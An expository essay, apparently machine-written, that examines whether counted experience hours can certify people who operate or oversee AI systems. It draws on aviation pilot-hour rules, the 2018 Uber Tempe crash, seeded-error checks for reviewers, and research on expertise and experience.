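# Whether Counted Experience Hours Can Certify Human Operators and Overseers of AI Systems

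## What it means to certify someone by hours

Licensing bodies in many dangerous trades decide who may practise partly by counting experience. Airline pilots log flight hours, surgeons log cases, nuclear control-room staff log shifts, and an authority sets the minimum. People who run or supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems now need some proof of fitness too, and counted experience is an obvious candidate because other trades have long used it. Whether it is sound depends on what a certificate is for and how a number of hours could serve that purpose.

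To certify someone, in the broad sense, is to declare with authority that they will later do a task to a given standard when nobody is checking. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, distinguish a licence, which a government requires before anyone may do the work, from certification in the narrower sense, which is usually voluntary and marks a more advanced level of practice. Both are mainly meant to protect the public, who often cannot tell a competent practitioner from an incompetent one.

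A certificate is therefore a prediction only that its holder will meet a minimum standard after the examination is over. Margolis and colleagues caution that licensing scores are not meant to forecast success in a job or to rank the people who pass. The link between test scores and real work is the hardest part of the claim to support. For a compulsory licence, the decisive comparison between people who passed and people who failed is impossible, because those who fail never practise. Voluntary certification does allow a comparison between certified and uncertified practitioners. Research cited by Margolis and colleagues found that board-certified physicians in internal medicine were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action, although physicians who seek a certificate may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the examination.

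An authority can base its prediction on how long the person has done the work, which courses they have finished, whether they passed an examiner's test, or how their past work turned out. Licensing bodies commonly ask for experience, education and an examination together. Records of results are rarer, although Margolis and colleagues think patient charts and case logs may eventually supplement or replace multiple-choice questions in medicine.

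Unlike the other grounds for certification, time served measures only how much experience someone has had. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, emphasises this difference in its definition of competency-based training, which Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, reproduces in its glossary entry *competency-based training*. ICAO says such training aims at benchmarked standards of performance, and contrasts it with programmes that aim simply at "prescribed levels of experience".

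### How hours enter a licence

The best-known hours requirement is the US rule that airline first officers, the second pilots on the flight deck, generally need 1,500 flight hours. Congress ordered the rule after a fatal crash in 2009. The figure refers to total time, meaning all the hours a pilot has logged, whatever the aircraft or conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the final rule, sets out the details. A first officer must hold an airline transport pilot certificate. The ordinary version requires an age of at least 23, the 1,500 hours, 50 hours in the relevant class of aeroplane, a training programme with classroom and simulator work, and knowledge and practical tests.

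Some pilots may qualify for a restricted version of the certificate with fewer hours. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* gives the current minimums as 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation degrees and 1,250 for graduates of two-year ones. A four-year aviation degree thus counts for 500 hours of flying. Pilots with the restricted certificate cannot serve as airline captains, which requires another 1,000 hours in airline or comparable operations.

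In this scheme, hours determine who may take the test, but applicants must still pass it. Under *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, an applicant must meet the experience requirement before attempting the practical test. Regulators can also specify what kinds of experience the hours must include. For the equivalent helicopter certificate, the eCFR's *§ 61.161 Aeronautical experience* requires 1,200 hours, including at least 500 of cross-country flying and 100 at night.

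### Operators, overseers and what they need

Two kinds of people might need a certificate to work with an AI system. An operator runs an automated system and can take over its task. For example, a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car, ready to steer or brake if the software goes wrong. An overseer has the assigned job of monitoring an AI system's behaviour or output and correcting, overriding or stopping it. One example is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient, as described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026).

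The distinction is between roles, and the same person can fill both. It matters because the work can go wrong at different points. Gaube and colleagues separate handover, in which a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a human spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. A safety driver who sees the danger but brakes badly has failed at handover. A radiologist may read scans very well and still fail at error detection by approving a report without noticing its mistake.

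Competence is the ability to do a specified task to a stated standard, in the conditions the job will involve. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2011), which governs pilot licensing in the European Union, defines competency similarly, as the skills, knowledge and attitude that a task requires. *Competency Assessment and Evaluation for Pilots, Instructors and Evaluators* (2023), from the airline trade association IATA, adds the conditions, which include the operating environment, the equipment and the amount of help an instructor gives. A claim that someone is competent is therefore incomplete unless it names the task and the conditions. A professional pilot, for instance, must meet a higher standard than a private pilot, in harder conditions, such as weather close to the permitted limits.

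Control, as distinct from competence, means being able to intervene in time to change what the system does, and attending closely enough to know when to do so. This definition draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs causal power (a real ability to affect the system or its consequences), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to choose an action), self-control (including the capacity to stay attentive) and fitting intentions. A broken stop button removes causal power. Watching autonomous vehicles can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which undermines self-control. A fully competent person can therefore lack control, because it also depends on the equipment, the staffing and the hour of the night.

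Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the automated system's help, such as how well a pilot flies by hand or how well a radiologist reads a scan with the software's markings hidden. Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss what the automation fails to flag. Sterz and colleagues quote an earlier description of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If a tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a clinician shows automation bias by accepting a false mark or by missing a real bleed because the tool didn't mark it.

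### The practical case for counting

Hours are easy to count. An inspector needs a logbook and a rule about which entries qualify, while a practical test needs an examiner, suitable equipment and an agreed standard. For the US rule, an industry committee proposed a credit system in which some kinds of flying would count for more than others. The FAA saw value in the weighting but rejected the scheme, partly because examiners would have found it too burdensome to calculate and verify each pilot's credit, and partly because it read the statute as forbidding such multipliers. A plain total spares the authority that work, but qualifying is expensive for pilots. AirlineGeeks reports an estimate from the Regional Airline Association, which represents the smaller carriers, that reaching the airline certificate now costs a pilot more than $80,000 to $100,000 on average.

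A requirement of 1,500 hours is also the same for every applicant and examiner, and no one has to judge whether a performance was good enough. Under IATA's approach, by contrast, each organisation defines its own final competency standard and has to train its assessors to apply it consistently. An inspector can also audit a total years later by comparing the log with an employer's or an aircraft's records, because each entry is dated and describes an event that other people may have recorded.

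Candidates also can't cram to meet an hours requirement. At forty hours a week, 1,500 hours of flying would take almost nine months, and in practice pilots can need several years. Persistence and luck help more with examinations, because candidates who fail can usually try again. Margolis and colleagues note that retakes make unqualified people more likely to pass.

The strongest argument for hours is that they expose people to conditions a short test cannot cover. A test samples a few tasks, while months of work bring bad weather, odd faults, tiredness and long stretches in which nothing happens. The APA, a pilots' union, told the FAA that there is "no substitute for experience" and that night, cross-country and instrument flying build skills that a classroom cannot teach or a simulator properly develop. The argument also applies to overseers. Almost anyone can stay alert for an hour while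 an examiner watches, but an overseer may have to stay alert through a whole quiet shift.

### The argument in five premises

These advantages show that hours are convenient to use, and that they may pick up something a test leaves out. They do not yet show that a person with enough hours is fit to work with an AI system. For that, the case needs something like the following argument:

1. The person spent the logged hours doing the task.
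2. Doing the task for that long produces competence.
3. The competence lasts until the moment of need.
4. It is the competence that operating or overseeing the AI system requires.
5. A threshold of hours separates fit from unfit people well enough to license on.

Therefore, an authority may certify a person as fit to operate or oversee the system on the strength of logged hours.

Premise 1 concerns the record. A log shows that time passed under some heading, but the argument holds only if that time was spent on the work itself. Congress evidently did not want to assume this, because it also asked that pilots have sufficient hours in difficult operating conditions. *Counting the Hours* (Werfelman, 2010) reports that then-FAA head Randy Babbitt opposed simply raising the total "without regard to the quality and nature of that time".

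Premise 2 is a claim about learning, and it is the premise on which the airlines and the pilots' groups disagreed most openly. JetBlue told the FAA that tying a pilot's knowledge and experience to total flight time was unjustified. The APA held that flying is the most effective way to gain the experience that matters. Both were talking about pilots, and the premise might hold for some tasks but not others.

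Premise 3 concerns time. A logged total never falls, however long ago the person earned it, so the argument assumes that the person's ability lasts too. European pilot licensing does not rely on that assumption alone, since it has a skill test for issuing a licence or rating and a separate proficiency check for keeping a rating valid.

AI bears on premise 4 because most people who could now claim long experience earned it by doing a task themselves, while the new job may consist of watching a machine do it. Regulators take a position on this premise whenever they decide whose hours count. In its 2013 rule, the FAA noted that time spent operating unmanned aircraft did not count towards the experience requirements for its pilot certificates, although the operators were flying in the ordinary sense of the word.

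The last premise is about populations, and it does not follow from the other four. Practice might make everyone better, but at such different speeds that no single number of hours separates the ready from the unready. Any threshold will also lead to certifying some people who are unfit and rejecting some who are fit. William Voss, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, warned of the second error when he said that airlines might have to pass over pilots with excellent skills who lacked the hours.

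Premise 5 could be true even if premise 2 is false. If weak performers tend to quit or lose their jobs early, the people who reach a high total will be better on average even if the later hours taught them nothing. An authority with good enough evidence for premise 5 could therefore license on hours without knowing why people with more hours perform better, at least while the job and the people entering it stayed the same. With a new kind of AI system, that evidence will usually be missing, and the authority has to rely on premises 1 to 4.

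How much the argument must prove depends on how an authority uses it. The US rule requires the hours before a test, so they need only add something that the test would miss. Where no accepted test exists, the certificate would have to rest on hours alone, and all five premises would have to be strong enough to support it. In either case, direct evidence for the threshold is hard to collect because people below it do not do the job, which also makes licensing examinations hard to check. Researchers can avoid this problem only where a threshold has changed over time, or where people enter the same job by routes with different minimums, as they do under the US exceptions.

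## What a logged hour records

Whether the person really spent the logged hours doing the task (premise 1) depends on what an entry in the log stands for. An hour in an airline cockpit could mean that the pilot was aboard (presence), had a job to do on the flight at the time (assigned duty), moved the controls by hand (physical control), or watched the aircraft and followed what it did (attention). An hour can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. A pilot asleep in the crew bunk is present but off duty, and a trainee in the observer's seat may pay close attention without having any duty. Physical control is also narrower than control in the sense used so far, because a person can have both hands on a wheel and still not notice a danger in time.

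US logging rules count different kinds of time as flight hours. *Pilot logbooks*, the eCFR rule as it stood in August 2026, requires pilots to enter the date, the flight time, the places, the aircraft, their role and conditions such as night or instrument flight, but not how much of the flight they flew by hand. Pilots can log time as pilot in command, the pilot with final responsibility, when they alone work the controls, are alone in the aircraft, are in charge of an airline flight, or are instructing. A qualified co-pilot can log time by occupying a crew seat in an aircraft that needs two pilots. Both pilots on an ordinary airline flight therefore log the full hour, although normally only one is flying.

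### Being aboard and being on duty

For at least one kind of experience, the FAA has ruled that only time spent seated at the controls and performing a pilot's duties counts. Pilots who have just trained on an airliner must fly some ordinary airline trips with a check pilot, an experienced pilot who supervises and assesses others. The rules call this operating experience, and the minimum after initial training on a jet is 25 hours. In 2013 Hugh Thomas, an FAA supervisor responsible for United Air Lines, asked the agency's lawyers whether those hours could include time a pilot spent resting, and indicated that some airlines might be counting all the time a pilot was airborne. Bury and Dragotta (2013) gave the ruling in reply, in *Legal interpretation regarding logging flight time towards the pilot operating experience requirements*.

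Thomas had supplied a sample itinerary, a round trip from San Francisco to Melbourne. The flights lasted 31 hours and 10 minutes, and the pilot rested for 12 hours and 27 minutes and sat at the controls for the other 18 hours and 43 minutes. A pilot who needs 25 hours would meet the requirement if all airborne time counted, but would fall 6 hours and 17 minutes short if only time at the controls did. The same rule requires 100 hours of airline flying soon after training, to consolidate new skills. A pilot would need four such trips if all airborne time counted, but six under the lawyers' reading.

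The counting rule, not cheating, would have caused the overstatement, because regulations require pilots to rest on flights of that length.

An earlier rule went further. From 1970 to 1995, it let first officers, but not captains, earn operating experience by watching another pilot from the jump seat, the spare seat on the flight deck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1988), which investigates US transport accidents, objected to the practice after a Continental Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Denver in 1987, killing 28 people. The investigators worried that a first officer might touch the controls of a real aeroplane for the first time with a full load of passengers aboard and an inexperienced captain in the other seat. They did not blame the rule for the Denver crash, because the first officer on that flight had performed the duties during his supervised flying.

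The NTSB's second objection, that a check pilot cannot evaluate a first officer who is only watching, matters more for certification. During supervised hours, the trainee practices and a qualified person can see the trainee work, but neither happens when the trainee only observes.

The FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995) ended the credit. Both commenters who addressed the change supported it and called passive observation ineffective. The new rule also required at least four operating cycles, each with a take-off, climb, cruise, descent and landing, and the trainee had to fly at least two of them. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, welcomed this as a safeguard against pilots meeting the hours on long flights without practising every phase. For some aircraft and some kinds of training, pilots could also replace up to half their required hours with extra take-offs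 and landings, one of each per hour replaced. By allowing this, the FAA in effect treated an hour of flying as partly a stand-in for the events it usually contains.

Observation has since returned, but it no longer earns credit. The FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) requires newly hired airline pilots to watch at least two operating cycles from the observer's seat before their operating experience begins.

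Flight engineers are a harder case because they are on duty and doing real work. A flight engineer is a third crew member, on older airliners and some military aircraft, who manages fuel, engines and other systems while the pilots fly. In a letter to Robert Whalen, the FAA (2022) said that military flight engineers may count one hour in three towards the 1,500 hours needed for an airline certificate, up to a limit of 500. A person with 1,500 hours as an engineer can therefore have a third of the required total before flying as a pilot.

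The FAA first gave the credit to airline engineers in 1968, reasoning that scheduled airline service, with its training and regular checks, taught more than flying a small aircraft "for pleasure on weekends". That is plausible, and a discount seems fairer than full credit or none. But the FAA gave no measurement to support a rate of one in three, and a different rate would have been just as easy to defend. In 2013, the agency declined to adopt this kind of weighting more generally. Anyone who sees only the final total can't tell 500 converted hours from 500 hours of flying.

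### Autopilot time

Pilots on duty at the controls may not be flying by hand. In 2014 Daniel Murphy asked the FAA whether a pilot could log autopilot time under the provision for the "sole manipulator of the controls". The agency's lawyers said yes in a March 2015 letter, *Legal Interpretation on the Application of 14 CFR §§ 61.51*. They reasoned that managing an autopilot is equivalent to manipulating the controls, just as a pilot manages the trim, which holds a control surface in position so that the pilot need not keep pushing, or a yaw damper, which steadies the aircraft's nose with small automatic rudder movements. They added that the pilot remains responsible for managing the autopilot properly, however sophisticated it is.

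An hour logged on autopilot shows that the pilot was on duty, but not that the pilot did the same work as one flying by hand. Trim and yaw dampers make hand-flying easier, but the pilot still points the aircraft, sees the result and corrects it from moment to moment. An autopilot takes over these tasks, while the pilot chooses the targets and checks the outcome. The pilot is still responsible for the flight but doesn't practise hand-flying, much as an editor may be fully responsible for a translation without having practised translating.

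Jared Allen, a lawyer for the pilots' association AOPA, accepts the FAA's reading, but his advice fits this reply. In *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged*, he calls the autopilot simply another system to manage, which the pilot has a duty to monitor at all times. He then suggests that pilots fly some practice approaches by hand to maintain proficiency. That suggestion would have little point if an hour with the autopilot gave the same practice as an hour without it.

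In the FAA's defence, its lawyers were answering Murphy's question, which was what a pilot may write in a logbook. Managing automation is also most of what airline pilots do, so a pilot who has done it for a thousand hours has been doing the job. Premise 1 may therefore be true of a certificate for normal operation and largely false of one for taking over when the automation fails. An operator needs to be fit for both. The problem is worse when a rule is meant to keep a skill fresh. Allen infers from the FAA's reasoning that an approach flown on autopilot would count towards the six instrument approaches pilots must fly every six months to stay current.

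Suppose a long-haul pilot flies by hand for five minutes of each ten-hour flight and logs all ten hours. After 150 flights, the log shows 1,500 hours, of which 12.5, or less than 1%, were flown by hand. A short-haul pilot who flies by hand for five minutes of each one-hour flight would have 125 hand-flown hours in the same total. An inspector could see from the entries that the second pilot had made ten times as many flights, but neither log would show the minutes flown by hand.

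The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found the FAA "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots fly manually. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it. If they were right, the average pilot would have 150 hands-on hours in 1,500, twelve times as many as the long-haul pilot in the example. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed their own data on autopilot use, although airlines could evidently obtain the information.

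The FAA could not rely on its tests to fill the gap either. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the agency told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of a mistake during the test. The audit is now ten years old, and a rule then due to take effect by 2019 added manually flown departures and arrivals to pilots' training, but it did not add a record of hand-flown time to the logbook.

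The auditors found monitoring, the other half of the modern pilot's job, just as hard to trace. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed mentioned it specifically. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for the call-outs in which pilots say aloud what they have done or noticed. The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop measures of monitoring, and reported that an examiner could, for example, check whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. The FAA agreed to define the duties of a monitoring pilot but declined to base training on such measures. An authority that has only a written duty to monitor knows what a pilot was supposed to do during a logged hour, but not whether the pilot did it.

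### Presence without attention

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how inattentive an operator with a good work record can be. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software was driving, with an operator at the wheel. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, so the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes her behaviour almost second by second.

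Her record made her look well qualified. She had worked for the company since June 2017, had completed a three-week training programme and had driven that route 73 times with the software in control. The company had never reprimanded her, and it had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, which it judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

But the video showed that the operator was looking down for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes (34%) that the car was moving on public roads before the crash. She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.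 The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. It ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors.

She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it, so her account would not have corrected the record.

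The company could have found out earlier, because every trip was recorded on video. Supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers before the crash. Spot checks usually followed a report that an operator had broken a rule. In late 2017 the company had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator looking at a phone. The NTSB named this ineffective oversight as a contributing cause of the crash.

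One crash cannot show how many operators behaved this way. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. Its checks were infrequent, so the true number may well have been higher.

Even without the video, 73 uneventful trips would have been weak evidence that the operator was paying attention. When the software handles almost everything, a trip usually ends the same way whether the operator watches the road or a television show, so a clean record mostly reflects how well the software drives.

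After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The company described this as a coaching tool, but a log of the same data could show how much of each hour an operator spent looking at the road. The log would still measure only gaze, and people can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

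### Totals that overstate

Some totals are wrong. Murphy had also asked whether a co-pilot who takes the controls could log the same hour both as pilot in command and as second in command. The FAA ruled that the co-pilot may log the hour either way but not both, because one hour in the air could then appear as two. It does allow a single hour to count towards several requirements. For example, an hour of cross-country flying at night counts towards both the cross-country and night minimums, but adds only one hour to the total.

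The records that an authority might use to verify a log can be unreliable too. Before the Denver crash, Continental ran a background check on the first officer, which described his earlier work as "very good" and said he had left voluntarily. According to the NTSB, the earlier employer had discharged him because he could not pass a flying check. His hours with that employer may have been genuine, but an authority that counted them would have learned nothing about how he flew.

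### A log for someone who approves AI output

An overseer who approves AI output has no physical controls. For a radiologist who signs reports drafted by an AI system, the closest equivalent is the power to correct or reject a draft. If the log records only three hours of "reviewing", it shows that the radiologist was present and assigned to review. To support premise 1, it would also have to show that the radiologist examined the drafts.

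Aviation's rules suggest what an overseer's log should record. It should leave out breaks, as the FAA's lawyers left out rest on the Melbourne trip. It should count completed cases as well as hours, for the same reason that the 1995 rule counts operating cycles, and note which cases were difficult or unusual. An overseer who watches five AI agents for an hour should log one hour and note the number of agents, by analogy with the ban on double logging.

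For each case, the log would then need to identify the version of the AI system and what it produced. It should also show whether the reviewer opened the underlying evidence (here, the scan), how long they spent on it and what they decided. Reviewing software could record most of this automatically, which would keep some of the ease of record-keeping that makes hours attractive. But a reviewer in a hurry could open every scan, wait a plausible time and approve the draft without reading the scan, and the log would look the same as a careful reviewer's.

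An authority can learn more from logged decisions than from logged clicks, but a list of approvals becomes less informative as the AI system improves. Suppose a reviewer approves 500 drafts in a row without a correction. If the system makes a mistake in one draft in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 500 were correct is less than 1%, so the reviewer has almost certainly missed something. If it makes a mistake in one draft in ten thousand, the chance is about 95%, and a careless reviewer would probably have the same record as a careful one.

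One remedy is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the ordinary cases and record which ones the reviewer catches. The log would also have to include correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejected, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted mistake. This takes more work than counting hours, because somebody has to write errors realistic enough to be missed and make sure that none of them reaches a patient.

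An authority reading such a log would probably care more about the errors caught than about the hours, but the hours would still help show when the errors were caught. If a reviewer finds nine out of ten planted errors in the first hour of a shift and four out of ten in the seventh, neither the total time nor the overall score would reveal the decline.

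## When time on a task builds skill

Suppose a log is accurate and its owner spent every hour doing the task. Premise 2 is that this much time on the task produces competence. For some tasks, it clearly can. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a college student who could at first repeat about 7 random digits from memory, and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. Yet highly experienced political experts may forecast distant events no better than people who read the newspaper. Whether hours are evidence of competence depends on whether an operator's or overseer's job is more like memorizing digits or forecasting political events.

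### Conditions for learning from experience

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds. Kahneman and Klein (2009) expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, but found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored experience to mind and that experience supplies an answer.

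People can acquire that skill only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. They also need to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders meet both conditions, because a burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon sees whether it stood. Stock traders lack valid cues because a share's price already reflects any useful public information about it, so more hours of trading won't build the skill.

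Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but didn't wash his hands in between. He therefore gave them the disease he had predicted, and each new case made him more confident.

Many jobs meet the conditions for some tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. A log of auditing hours would combine both activities in one total, and the auditors may not know the limits of their skill. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so an authority cannot solve this by asking experienced people to rate their own skill.

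Their paper synthesizes other people's research and doesn't run its own test. It also concerns intuitive judgement, and someone can learn an explicit procedure from a manual when neither condition is met. But the central claim is widely shared. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

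### Watching a reliable machine

A reliable machine provides a very regular environment for the person watching it, as long as it works. After a few hundred hours, a safety driver knows how the car usually takes a junction and may notice at once when it does something odd. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise anomalies as a mark of real expertise, so a driver can learn something useful even from hours when nothing goes wrong.

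An AI system's failures are harder to learn. A worn sensor may produce the same warning signs each time it fails, but an AI system can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, leaving no cue in the sentence itself. A software update can also change how the system fails, so that cues the overseer has already learned become useless or misleading.

Feedback is a bigger problem. Good outcomes reveal little about the person when the machine is nearly always right, as with the 73 uneventful trips before the Tempe crash. Intervening can also remove the evidence, because a safety driver who brakes will often never find out whether the car would have braked by itself. A driver who brakes too often can therefore go on believing that every intervention prevented a crash, much as the physician believed in his hunches.

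### Hypothetical 1: an emergency every 10,000 hours

Suppose an emergency occurs at random, at a constant average rate of once per 10,000 hours of operation. An operator's chance of facing at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10,000). For 1,500 hours the chance is about 14%, so about 86 of every 100 operators would reach the threshold without facing one.

| Logged hours | Chance of at least one emergency | Chance of at least two |
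|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 14% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 80% |

A 95% chance of meeting the emergency at least once takes about 30,000 hours, or thirty years' work at 1,000 hours a year. Even then, many people would have met it only once or twice, which is too few times to count as the prolonged practice Kahneman and Klein have in mind. If engineers made the emergency ten times rarer, the chance of meeting it in 1,500 hours would fall to 1.5%. Better automation therefore makes the same number of hours weaker evidence that an operator can handle its failures, which is one reason trades rehearse emergencies in simulators.

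### Hypothetical 2: a reviewer who rarely hears about mistakes

An overseer may encounter dozens of AI errors and still learn little from them. Suppose an overseer reviews 30 AI decisions an hour for 500 hours, and 0.5% of the decisions are wrong. That makes 15,000 decisions and 75 errors, or about one error every seven hours. The overseer can learn from a missed error only if someone later points it out.

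If the overseer catches 45 of the 75 errors and approves the other 30, and complaints and audits later reveal 3 of those 30, the overseer knows of 48 errors and remembers catching 45 of them. That looks like a detection rate of 94%, but the true rate is 60%. The overseer also remembers approving the 27 undiscovered errors as correct decisions. If those errors had a feature in common, the overseer has had 27 experiences that wrongly taught them the feature is harmless.

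If a colleague checked every case and reported all 30 misses the next day, the same 500 logged hours would include ten times as many corrections.

### Experience and job performance

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 independent samples of workers to measure the correlation between people's experience before joining an organisation and how well they then did. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

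Across 44 samples with 11,785 people, the corrected correlation between earlier experience and job performance was 0.06. It was 0.11 for performance in training and 0.00 for whether people left. For experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations, the correlation with job performance was hardly higher, at 0.07.

A correlation of 0.06 is close to useless for choosing individuals. If experience and performance both followed a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 people with above-average experience would also perform above average, compared with 50 by chance.

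Earlier reviews found a stronger correlation. In *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance*, a review first published in 1995, Quinones, Ford and Teachout (2001) estimated it at 0.27 from 44 samples with 25,911 people. On the same assumption, that raises the figure from 52 in 100 to about 59. In LSE Business Review, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors explain that earlier studies typically counted time in the person's current job or organisation, whereas theirs counted time elsewhere. A job with the same title can differ a great deal between employers, and having held it doesn't show how well the person did it.

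For certification, the older figure is the better guide to time on type, meaning hours earned on the system a person will operate. The newer figure is closer to the case where an authority accepts hours earned on a different system, or hours spent doing by hand the work that an AI system now does. Neither figure comes from a licensing scheme. Employers had already selected the people in these samples, sometimes for their experience, and such selection tends to shrink a correlation.

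### Physicians' years in practice

Medicine has more direct measures of quality than a supervisor's opinion. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles with 62 evaluations that related physicians' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 evaluations (52%), every outcome got worse as age or years in practice increased. Another 13 found a decline on some outcomes and no relation on others, and 13 found no relation at all. Only one found improvement on every outcome. Excluding studies in which physicians reported their own behaviour did not change the pattern much.

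What the studies measured largely explains this. All 12 studies of knowledge found that it declined with experience. In one, physicians under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in ones that trials had discredited. Another 43 evaluations tested whether physicians followed current standards for diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Recent graduates have an advantage in these evaluations because they learned those standards in training.

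Only 7 evaluations measured patient outcomes. The strongest covered 39,007 people hospitalized with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the physician had graduated. The estimate was less than twice its standard error, so the evidence was borderline.

Later research is more favourable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (Ajmi and Aase, 2021) reviewed 52 studies published after the earlier review's search ended. Of 63 evaluations, 27 (43%) found at least partly better care from more experienced physicians, 22 (35%) found no relation and 14 (22%) found at least partly worse care. Among 11 studies of safety, 6 favoured more experienced physicians and none favoured less experienced ones. Four of those 6 included only surgical patients. Unlike the 2005 review, this one also accepted the number of cases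 treated as a measure of experience.

The split between surgery and other medicine has persisted. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 observational studies covering 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, although the differences in operative mortality were inconsistent. Across the only three studies of medical care, patients of younger physicians seemed to do better. The reviewers rated no study as having a low risk of bias.

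Surgery fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions well, since a surgeon who cuts a vessel sees the blood at once. But a physician who prescribes an outdated drug may never learn that a newer one would have worked better. This difference in feedback may explain what these reviews found, but the explanation is unproven because none of them measured feedback.

One large study covered by Ajmi and Aase examined a task much like an overseer's: detecting precancerous growths during endoscopy. Among 104,618 patients, physicians less than nine years out of training detected growths at a rate 6% higher than physicians 27 to 51 years out. This may be because physicians who miss a growth usually don't find out at the time, but more recent training or better eyesight could also explain the gap.

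### What deliberate practice adds

The idea that 10,000 hours make an expert comes from a 1993 study by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. The researchers asked violinists to estimate how many hours they had practised over their lives. By age 20, the best group averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson's team argued that differences in accumulated practice could largely explain differences in performance.

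*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) sets out the criteria for deliberate practice. A qualified teacher trains the student individually and sets a goal that the student can picture. The exercise gives immediate feedback, and the student repeats it with corrections. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job "naïve practice", and they reject the idea that 10,000 hours is a magic number. Ericsson estimates that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

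*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested how much practice explains differences in performance between people, using 88 studies with 11,135 participants. According to the paper's later corrected figures, practice explained 14% of the variance overall: 24% in games, 23% in music, about 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions is weak evidence against licensing by hours, because it rests on seven results from 321 people in occupations as different as military flying, refereeing and selling insurance. It reflects a lack of research more than a failure of practice to help.

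In the figures first published, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones. The study's example of an unpredictable activity was handling an aviation emergency, which is the sort of task an operator must be ready to take over.

Ericsson objected that the meta-analyses counted too many activities as practice. In a 2016 commentary, he complained that *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016), a later meta-analysis, included group activities, play, competitions and even watching games on television. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results from the 2014 collection that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error.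 Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had rejected studies he had earlier cited in support of his own theory.

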